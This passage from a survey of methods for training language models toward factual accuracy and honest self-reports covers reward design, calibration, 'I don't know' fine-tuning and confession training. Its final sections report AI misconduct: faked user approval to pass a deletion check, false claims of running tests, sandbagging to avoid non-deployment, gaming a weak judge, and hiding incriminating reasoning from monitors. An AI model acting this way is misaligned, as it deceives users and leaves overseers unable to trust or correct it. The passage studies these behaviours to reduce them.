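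When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this reward, precision rose by only about one point on biographies and three on general questions. They used a tenth of the original training steps, so the result is weak evidence about the full method. Even with the relevance term included, the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, which gives the model an incentive to pad. The short training run had not yet made padding more common, however. Removing irrelevant claims from the biographies lowered the number of supported claims per answer by 1.4 for the untrained model and 1.1 for the trained one.

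### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) return to a single verdict on the whole answer. A model checks the answer against passages retrieved from the web, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. This is two to four times as fast as checking each claim, and padding can't compensate for an error.

With Qwen3-8B, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, slightly lower than the 40.6% with VeriScore as the reward. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, a test of preferences between chatbot answers, the all-or-nothing model scored 53.9 and the VeriScore model 42.2, compared with 54.7 before training. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed,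 from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had cut about three-quarters of its false claims.

That is a strong result for a reward that gives no credit for detail. An extra claim can only lower the chance of getting a 1, so the model would do best to make one safe claim or say "I don't know", which also gets a 1. In the terms of the first view, the threshold t is 1. The KL term has to prevent these shortcuts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set its weight β to 0.001 in one comparison, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 stopped this. The balance between precision and detail therefore depends on β, which has nothing to do with facts and which a developer has to set by trial and error.

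*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two kinds of reward and found little difference between them, while the choice of model mattered far more. The paper measured F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 61.5 to 68.0 and 68.1 respectively.

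### A checklist of what the model knows

Another way to reward detail is to work out in advance which facts a good answer could include. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) take these facts from the model itself. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones as a checklist. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true.

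During training, an answer gets credit for the share of the checklist it covers, for agreeing with the checklist on the items it mentions, and for the average truthfulness score of all its claims. Because the checklist contains only facts the model has already produced, the reward doesn't push the model to guess at things it never knew. Training also needs no searches, and scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore.

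The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 43.5% | 51.1% |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 50.8% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 42.2% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.8% |

The truthfulness score alone made the model much more accurate but nearly halved the number of facts it gave. With both rewards, precision rose by 12 points and recall didn't fall. A reward based on precision checked by search did worse on both measures, with 53.2% recall and 47.3% precision. However, the method can't teach new facts, and any false belief that the Wikipedia check misses stays on the list.

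### An error penalty for each claim

The points system in the first table comes from *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026). Each included claim scores 1 if it is supported and 0 if not, minus a fixed 0.6, and an omitted claim scores 0. Dividing these scores by 0.4 gives 1 for a true claim, −1.5 for a false one and 0 for an omission, which is the error penalty of the first view with λ = 1.5. The model should include a claim if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

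This makes the trade-off between precision and detail explicit. Saying less lowers the reward unless the omitted claims were doubtful, and a developer can choose the threshold directly. Padding also raises the reward a lot, as the 10.0 in the table shows, so Liu and Wang give −1 to any response that fails a separate relevance check.

On biographies, 65.9% of their trained model's claims were supported, compared with 47.1% for the model from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. However, they took the second figure from the earlier paper, where the untrained Llama model scored 25.9%. The same untrained model scored 45.7% in their own tests. Each method therefore improved on its own starting point by 20 or 21 points, and the apparent lead of 19 points comes from the difference in how the two papers measured support.

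### Confidence in single claims

Even the best of these models still make false claims, so readers need to know which ones to doubt. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to write a number from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A checker gives each sentence a factuality score f between 0 and 1, and the reward is based on the average over sentences of

f × ln q + (1 − f) × ln(1 − q)

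This method applies the log score from the second view to each sentence. Any score for confidence alone would give a high reward to obvious falsehoods marked with 0 confidence, so Zhang and colleagues add smaller rewards for informativeness and format. They report that the answers stayed as long and as accurate as before.

Llama 3 8B, trained on one set of topics and tested on biographies, had a Brier score of 0.10 and a calibration error of 0.11. The strongest earlier method, which samples several answers and measures how well they agree, scored 0.20 and 0.30. On another test set, it took about 20 times as long.

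Training a model to be both accurate and well calibrated is harder when answers are long. When Liu and Wang added a Brier term for each claim to their reward, about 95% of the model's stated confidences ended up above 0.9. They give two reasons. First, training removes false claims, so high confidence is correct for most of the claims that remain. Second, GRPO compares whole responses that make different claims, so differences in accuracy outweigh differences in calibration. RLCR avoids much of the second problem because the responses it compares all answer the same short question.

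The paper's solution is to train confidence first, on pairs of responses that make the same claims but state different confidences. Accuracy is then trained with GRPO, with the reward applied only to the claim tokens, not the confidence numbers. On one test this gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the best joint version, with about the same accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the paper's method, because the Brier term in the joint reward can add as much as 1 point per claim. A false claim with 0% confidence then earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the joint reward no longer discourages doubtful claims.

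Wu and colleagues train a model to write a mathematical solution in steps and state its confidence in each, but they check only the final answer, so they need no labels for individual claims. They combine the step confidences into a single q and use RLCR's reward. One version multiplies the confidences. If a wrong ten-step solution has 80% confidence in every step, q is already low, at 11%, so the reward does little to lower the 80%. The other version takes the minimum, so the model must give at least one step 11% confidence to state the same q. The natural choice is the step most likely to be wrong.

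They reused the 100 very hard problems from their test of whole answers, and GPT-5 judged each step. The AUROC for steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the product and 0.79 after training with the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 0.72. The PPO critic had been strong in the earlier test but was no use here. Its estimate dropped when the working reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

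All of these tests were in mathematics, where one faulty step usually invalidates the result. A biography has no final answer to check, and a wrong birthplace doesn't make the other claims false. The method therefore seems better suited to arguments and calculations than to lists of facts.

### Invented citations and quotations

A citation makes at least two claims, that the source exists and that it supports the sentence. A program can check that the source exists by looking up a paper in a library catalogue or a case in court records. It can also check a quotation by searching the source for the exact words. These checks take little compute, and confident wording can't bias them, though it can bias a model judge.

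If a model were rewarded just for citing sources that exist, it could easily game the reward by attaching a real but irrelevant paper to every sentence. A genuine quotation can also mislead out of context. And since catalogues have gaps, a failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented. A sensible reward would count a failed search against a citation, but give no credit for finding the source until a judge had compared it with the claim.

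*Thomson* (2026) describes a reward for this second part. For direct support, a model judge checks each claim only against the citations in the same paragraph. A claim without a citation can still earn credit if it follows from something the answer has already established. *EG-GRPO* (2026) rewards a model's searches instead of its final text. A judge finds the earliest source that supports each fact the question requires, and the model earns nothing for finding the same evidence again.

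### When the checker is wrong

Deciding whether a claim is supported takes judgement, so these rewards depend on how well the checker does it. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half of which it had rejected. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

These figures imply that, in this sample, the checker accepted roughly 73% of good claims and 4% of bad ones. A claim with probability p of being good then has a 0.04 + 0.69p chance of passing. Under the points system, a claim is worth including if that chance is above 60%, which requires p to be above about 0.8. The developer has therefore set a threshold of 0.6 but is unknowingly training for one of about 0.8. The model would also learn to report 73% confidence in a fact it is certain of.

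A developer could correct for random errors, but these probably aren't random, because a true claim about an obscure person is less likely to have evidence online. The reward would teach a model to prefer well-documented facts, even when it also knows obscure ones. The choice of evidence also has a large effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points. *FARCA* (2026) weights each fact's score by its reliability, which could limit the influence of doubtful verdicts.

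A checker doesn't have to be a powerful model to be useful. In one version of their method, Zhang and colleagues used a copy of the model they were training and gave it the evidence to read. The trained model's confidence was still well calibrated when GPT-4o judged the facts.

The all-or-nothing reward penalises an answer only when the documents contradict it, so it spares obscure truths but also lets through many fabrications. If a model invents a minor prize for a little-known chemist, no web page is likely to contradict it. A developer has to choose between a checker that discourages some true claims and one that misses inventions nobody has written about. With either checker, a model that gives the wrong birthplace learns at most to leave it out, because the reward doesn't contain the right one.

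## Fourth view: show the model a better answer

A correction does contain the right birthplace. The fourth proposal is to show the model what to write instead, using a target answer, an expression of doubt or a comment on what went wrong.

The first argument for using target answers is that they specify more than a reward does. A penalty lowers the probability of a wrong answer, but the lost probability may go to another wrong answer. A target answer specifies which token to make more likely at every position. It can also introduce behaviour that the model almost never shows. If a model replies "I don't know" once in a thousand responses, fewer than 1% of GRPO groups of eight will contain that reply, so a reward for it will rarely have anything to reinforce. Fine-tuning on that reply raises its probability from the first example.

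In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a small open model, Granite-3.3-2B, on competition mathematics. The prompt allowed "I don't know", but the model gave that answer for only 0.03% of problems. They then trained the model with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.25 for abstaining, and it stopped abstaining altogether. In another run, they first fine-tuned the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, that model abstained on 39% of the problems.

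But compared with the first run, errors fell only from 34% to 26%, while correct answers fell from 66% to 35%. The test had only about 100 questions, and the second run used a lower reward for abstaining. Fine-tuning had easily taught the model the phrase, but random labels can't teach a model when to use it.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The obvious remedy is to put the phrase only where the model lacks the answer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early and influential way to do this:

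1. Ask the pretrained model every training question once.
2. Use the answer key to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. Write a target for each question. In the main version, every target gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In a variant, an expression of ignorance replaces the answers the model got wrong.
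4. Fine-tune the model on these targets in the usual way.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tried the variant with a stricter test of ignorance. They sampled 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S and replaced the training answer with "I don't know" only if all 170 were wrong. The table compares both versions with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. The R-Tuning figures are for LLaMA-13B, an early open model, on short factual questions.

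| Experiment | Targets | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, subjects seen in training | All answers | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| | Some "I don't know" | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| R-Tuning, new subjects | All answers | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| | Some "I don't know" | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| Gekhman and colleagues | All answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| | Some "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

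In the first comparison, errors and correct answers both fell by 28 points, which is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. The other two trade-offs were much better. On new subjects, R-Tuning reduced errors by 51 points and correct answers by 19, and Gekhman and colleagues reduced errors by 35 points and correct answers by 7.

Out-of-date labels probably explain the first result. The pretrained LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of those questions correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%. R-Tuning labels each question before that improvement, so it teaches the model to decline many questions that it would have learned to answer. The finished model attempted 44% of the questions, close to the share that the pretrained model answered correctly.

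The number of attempts also sets a threshold, much as λ does. With a single attempt, a question that the model answers correctly with probability p gets an "I don't know" label with probability 1 − p. A model that imitates these labels perfectly will usually decline when p is below 0.5, which is the threshold for λ = 1. With 170 independent attempts, a question with a p of 1% still keeps its factual answer 82% of the time. A model trained on these labels learns to attempt questions it will nearly always get wrong. This may be one reason the model in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment was wrong on 38% of the questions it attempted, compared with 13% for R-Tuning on familiar subjects.

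### Why the labels must fit the model

The same labels can be right for one model and wrong for another. Suppose a strong model can answer 80% of a set of questions and a weak one 40%. Labels made for the strong model would teach the weak one to bluff, by training it to give specific answers to many questions it can't answer, while training the strong model on labels made for the weak one would teach it to decline questions it could have answered.

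*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains why a mismatch is so harmful. When a model can't link a training question to its answer, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Its best "blind guess" is the distribution of answers that minimises the total loss over all the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this guess when later given an unfamiliar question.

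They tested this by training seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

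A second experiment, on trivia, compared three sets of targets. A model trained on only correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples declined more often instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen examples, and the model trained on it declined questions no more often when they were unfamiliar. Only the placement of the labels differed between the second and third sets, so this is the cleanest evidence that the labels must match the model's knowledge.

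Jha and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they used labels based on the model's own errors, the model got 21% of the mathematics problems right and 34% wrong, both worse than with random labels. But about 60% of the matched labels were "I don't know", compared with 30% of the random ones, and Jha and colleagues attribute the worse results to this imbalance. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of matching labels to the model's errors from the effect of using twice as many refusals.

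Rewards can also shape the blind guess. Kang and colleagues trained models with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, the models guessed at unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, which is equivalent to λ = 1.5, they increasingly abstained on them. A reward model has its own blind guess. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data all contained correct answers, it later rated unfamiliar answers as correct, so it could reward fabrications about obscure subjects. Kang and colleagues recommend training reward models to err towards low scores on unfamiliar answers.

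### Choosing which facts to teach

A true correction can also do harm. Fine-tuning data often contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of training on such facts by varying their share of a fixed-size training set. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts.

The model learned the new facts slowly. Early in training, it had learned most of the familiar facts but few of the new ones. The new facts did no harm until later in training, when the model memorised them. When every fact in the training set was new, accuracy on other facts that the model had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 96% at the best stopping point to 56% after 50 passes through the data. Across all the training sets, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional 10% of the data made up of newly memorised facts.

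A simple precaution is therefore to stop training early or remove the unfamiliar facts. But keeping only the best-known facts would be a mistake. Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

Gekhman and colleagues also found a smaller drop in accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, and took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on newer open models that learning new facts reduces accuracy on known ones. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points, but held steady when the training set contained only familiar facts. The paper's evidence suggests, however, that the cause is interference between similar names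 rather than a general habit.

They taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, like "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model memorised both sets completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece made it more likely to put Milan there too. If the model had instead learned a general habit of bluffing, both sets should have lowered its accuracy. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly taught answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

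This doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because they studied what a model writes about subjects it never knew, while Kaplan and colleagues studied why it forgets things it did know. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts could easily cause both problems, which need different fixes: "I don't know" labels for unknown subjects, and protection of existing knowledge to prevent forgetting.

Kaplan and colleagues tried two kinds of protection. One was to update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Accuracy on known facts stayed at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. The other was self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. They saved a copy of the model early in training and then minimised

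loss on the training answers + KL(saved copy ‖ model in training)

with the second term averaged over the tokens of the answers. This cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. On ordinary instruction data, where facts appear only in passing, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

### Removing unfamiliar claims from long answers

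Long answers are harder to clean because one target can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cleans them claim by claim. A stronger model splits each target answer into claims and writes five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim stays if answers to at least two questions support it and answers to no more than two questions contradict it. The stronger model then rewrites the target without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

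Becker and colleagues applied this method to 3,468 training conversations, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the result, and then asked the model for 500 biographies. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and three other ways of preparing the same data.

| Training targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
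| The base model's own answers, fact-checked | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original answers without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Original answers without claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The recall test gave the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused half the requests. When it wrote a biography, it made about 10 supported claims, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, and about 8 unsupported ones instead of 18. Some of that improvement must come from refusing to write about more obscure people. Becker and colleagues found that the ordinary model hallucinated on nearly all the biographies their model refused, though on another test set their model also refused some well-known subjects.

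The method in the fourth row drops claims to which the base model gives a low probability. It removed nearly a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Developers who want informative answers may prefer it, while those who mainly want to avoid errors may prefer the recall test.

The second row shows the limits of using a model as its own teacher. The model's answers stay closer to what it knows, but they also contain its false beliefs and inventions, and training on them repeats those errors. A model can be a useful teacher only if it has information the student lacks.

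### Feedback in words

Written feedback can provide that information. A reviewer might point out that an answer cites a nonexistent source, or a program might return an error message. This feedback isn't itself a good answer, so training needs a way to turn it into a change in probabilities.

The most direct way to use a written comment is to put it in the prompt, have the model revise its answer, and then fine-tune the model to give the revised answer without the comment. The revised answer is then an ordinary training target, with the same risks as any other.

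Another way is to include the feedback in the training prompt. Each example contains a question, a comment and the answer that received it, so the model learns what kinds of answer go with "invents a source" and with "accurate, and clear about what is uncertain". After training, the developer puts the favourable comment in every prompt. Even bad answers are useful for this training, and nobody has to convert comments into scores. But if reviewers praise answers that merely sound careful, the model will learn to produce those.

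Critique-guided reinforcement learning combines comments with a reward. It can help when all the responses GRPO samples for a problem are wrong and so provide no training signal. If a critique helps the model write a correct revision, that revision replaces one of the wrong responses. It then scores above the group's average, so the update can reinforce it. But the model might be extremely unlikely to write the same text without the critique in the prompt, so developers have to keep such updates from becoming too large.

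Self-distillation can also use feedback. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. It doesn't write anything, but computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training then minimises, summed over the tokens of the answer,

KL(student, given the question ‖ teacher, given the question and the feedback)

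Suppose the student writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", after giving Sydney a probability of 60% and Canberra 30%. The feedback is that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital. With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher gives Sydney 2% and Canberra 95%. Both models give similar probabilities to the words "The capital of Australia is", so training barely changes those. Almost all of the update is to the last word, where Sydney becomes less likely and Canberra more likely. A reward for the whole answer would have penalised every word equally.

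Kaplan and colleagues describe a very similar 2026 method, SDFT, in which the teacher sees an expert's demonstration instead of a comment. In their own method, the teacher is an earlier copy of the model with no extra information, so it can preserve old knowledge but can't correct a mistake.

Mathematics and code suit all these methods, since a program that fails its tests automatically produces detailed feedback. Success there wouldn't show whether the methods help with factual honesty, because an error message usually helps a model apply skills it already has, while a factual correction may supply information it never learned.

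The Australian example works because the student already gave Canberra a 30% chance. Suppose instead that the question is an obscure chemist's birthday and the feedback supplies the date. The teacher becomes confident because the date is in its prompt, but the student's prompt doesn't include it. Copying the teacher would train the student to state an unfamiliar fact with confidence, and Kang and colleagues found that this kind of training leads to bluffing. If the feedback were "you have no good source for this date", the teacher would probably hedge or leave the date out, and the student could learn to do the same. For honesty, feedback on what the model can support may therefore be better than feedback that supplies the missing fact.

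### A record of past confidence

Feedback can also work without any training, if it stays in the prompt. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, have a model play a game before it answers real questions. It answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, each with four options, and states its confidence q. Its score for each is

30 × log₂(4q) if right, and 30 × log₂(4(1 − q)/3) if wrong

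This is a version of the log score, adjusted so that a random guess with 25% confidence scores zero. An answer with 90% confidence gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. At 99% confidence, it gains 60 or loses 187.

The prompt for each real question then includes a record of all 50 rounds, with running totals and comments such as "You are currently overconfident". The prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step. Fang and colleagues tested the parts separately on four models and three sets of questions, covering trivia, academic subjects and school mathematics. The table gives the averages.

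| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step instruction | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The full method cut calibration error by more than half, but the step-by-step instruction alone produced four-fifths of that reduction. Much of the instruction's effect came from mathematics, where models did badly when they answered without working through the problem first. One model went from 13% of problems right to 85% with the instruction alone. The record helped more on trivia, where the instruction lowered the same model's ECE from 0.199 to 0.156 and adding the record lowered it to 0.093.

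It is less clear how the record works. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler score, which adds q − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. They call this rule proper, but it has the same flaw as the linear penalty described earlier, because a model that is more than 50% likely to be right scores best on average by stating the highest confidence allowed. If models were working out how to maximise their score, this rule should have made them overconfident, but the average ECE was only 0.011 higher than with the log score. A game of 10 rounds also did about as well as one of 50. The models may just be responding to the comment that they are overconfident, in which case a one-line warning might work nearly as well.

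### Does the model learn doubt, or only its wording?

Adding the record to the step-by-step prompt improved calibration but lowered AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677. The models' confidence fell overall without becoming a better guide to which answers were right. This is the main worry about the fourth view, because a model may copy the wording of doubt from a target answer without linking it to how likely its own answer is to be right.

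Refusals of impossible questions are weak evidence against this, because a model that had become reluctant to answer anything would also refuse them. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B declined 96% to 98% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues gave the original LLaMA-13B only the questions that the retrained model had answered rather than refused. It got 79% of them right, compared with 42% of all the questions. On subjects the retrained model had not seen in training, the figures were 69% and 34%. The retrained model's refusals therefore matched gaps in the original model's knowledge, even on new subjects.

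The same method failed with a weaker model, OpenLLaMA-3B, on multiple-choice exam questions. After training, the model declined 94% of them and got only 22% of the rest right, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Before training, it had also scored at about chance level, so questions were labelled as known mostly by luck, and the labels gave it almost no basis for learning which questions to decline.

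Training a model to say "I don't know" on one subject can also make it decline questions it could have answered on another. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions in the style of R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the target whenever all 256 attempts had failed. On similar questions with retrieved documents, errors fell from 49% with ordinary fine-tuning to 33%, while correct answers fell only from 51% to 48%. But on school mathematics, the model declined 91% of the problems and got 2% right, whereas the original model had solved 83%.

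Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, with no "I don't know" labels, also cut accuracy in mathematics to 16%, so the refusals weren't the only cause. The model had not written either set of targets itself. When Wei and colleagues instead used the model's own reasoning as targets, choosing attempts that ended in the right answer or in a justified "I don't know", it still solved 80% of the mathematics problems. But in this case it did not learn when to doubt its answers. It was wrong on 49% of the factual questions, up from 44% before any training.

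## Fifth view: reward the model for admitting a fabrication

Models also make false statements about their own work. A coding assistant may report that all the tests passed when it never ran them, and a chatbot may summarise a file it didn't open or describe an image the user forgot to attach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a case that the company's monitoring caught. Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and it passed the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. Anthropic saw the model get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports similar cases at OpenAI, including models that hid mistakes and made up data.

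If a model falsely reports that it ran tests, the task's log of commands shows that it didn't, whereas exposing a wrong birthday or an invented citation takes a search outside the conversation. The model can usually read that log when it writes its report, so it often has what it needs to report truthfully. Giving credit for "I don't know" is little help here, because the right report is "I didn't run the tests".

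One of the two faults can become less common while the other becomes more common. In automated tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. But on factual questions without a search tool, it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

Some false reports are still honest errors. In a very long task, for example, a model may have only a summary of its earlier steps. A log also can't settle every claim, since it shows whether the tests ran but not whether the code is free of bugs.

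### Why an admission needs its own reward

If a grader gives less credit to work in which the model admits a fabrication, training discourages such admissions. The fifth proposal is therefore to reward honesty separately from success.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while code that exploits a weakness in the grading has a 50% chance of getting the reward. If a single grader rewards only success and gives nothing to a model that admits cheating, the model earns the most reward on average by cheating and denying it.

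Now suppose the developer asks for a separate report after the answer, and a second judge scores only the report's honesty. This judge accepts a false denial half the time and a truthful report 90% of the time. The table shows the average rewards.

| Behaviour | Single reward for success | Separate rewards: answer | Separate rewards: report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, truthful report | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
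| Cheating, then denying it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheating, then admitting it | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With separate rewards, a truthful report scores best whatever the answer was. The model keeps the reward it got by cheating even if it admits to cheating. But cheating still earns five times as much reward as an honest attempt, so the training still favours cheating.

A developer could try to fix both problems by adding an honesty bonus to the single reward. In this example, the bonus would have to exceed 1 for the honest attempt to score best, so the developer would have to reward honesty more than success. The required bonus depends on how much the model can gain by cheating, which varies between tasks and is rarely known to the developer. A bonus that is too small would still train the model to deny what it did.

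Keeping the report's reward separate from the answer's also prevents a model from gaining by breaking a rule and admitting it. If the report's reward counted towards the answer, this could happen because a judge may find it easier to confirm "I broke this rule" than "I followed every rule".

### OpenAI's confession experiment

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, at the time one of the company's most capable models. The training has four steps:

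1. The model answers a request and receives a reward for the usual qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a "confession" about that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
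4. A separate reward model scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of uncertainties.

The second reward applies only to the text of the confession. The judge has no answer key showing whether the model broke an instruction, because a developer who had one could penalise the violation directly instead of rewarding a confession. The method relies on it being easier for the model to write a truthful account, backed by evidence, than a false one that convinces the judge.

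OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in training, designed to provoke scheming, exploitation of graders, disobedience and hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, it depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. The same 4.4% would mean that the model admitted 91% of its violations if it misbehaved in half the cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

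Barak and colleagues at OpenAI later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to list the behaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. When it had behaved well, it usually said so or didn't raise the matter, both before and after training, so the extra admissions didn't come from a general tendency to admit failures.

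Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model sometimes gave wrong answers deliberately to stay below that score. After training, it often admitted the wrong answers without giving the reason. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, but the omission matters because the reason distinguishes deliberate failure from an ordinary mistake.

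One experiment used a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to add labels such as "(12)" to sentences of the wrong length, so the judge passed more answers that broke the rule. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly every failure.

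This shows that a confession can be reliable even when its judge is easy to fool. But the task suited the method unusually well, because even a judge that counts poorly can check one sentence once the confession has identified it. Many other false reports would take more work to check.

OpenAI also describes the experiment as a small proof of concept. Almost all the missed admissions came from genuine confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. Confession is therefore a better remedy for invented work than for invented facts, because a model can check its record to see whether it ran a test but may have no way to tell a made-up birthday from a remembered one.

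### When a denial is easier

Training favours honesty only if the judge accepts truthful admissions more often than false denials. In the example above, those rates were 90% and 50%. If a more capable model could write denials that the judge accepted 95% of the time, the same reward would favour denial.

Barak and colleagues argue that admissions have a natural advantage because the model can point to the evidence. That is plausible when the violation is obvious, but it does little to help a judge refute a denial. To do that, the judge may have to examine the whole task, which is as hard as checking the original answer. More generally, penalising only the falsehoods that a grader detects can favour those that are harder to detect.

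A second model can also look for false reports by monitoring a reasoning model's chain of thought, which is its written working. Barak and colleagues compared monitors that could read the chain of thought, the confession or both. In many cases, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The monitors often had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which a confession about broken instructions isn't designed to reveal. A confession may also miss problems that the model isn't asked about.

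An advantage of confessions is that they still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. That may become more useful, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

Related methods provide some evidence from outside OpenAI. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. They then became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests, so a habit of admitting errors can carry over to quite different behaviour.

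*Split Personality Training* also identifies a weakness in OpenAI's design. The rewards are separate, but both change the same model, so training confessions could still affect the main answers. The paper's own method puts the honesty training in a small add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so the training can neither improve nor harm that answer.

### False reports in recent models

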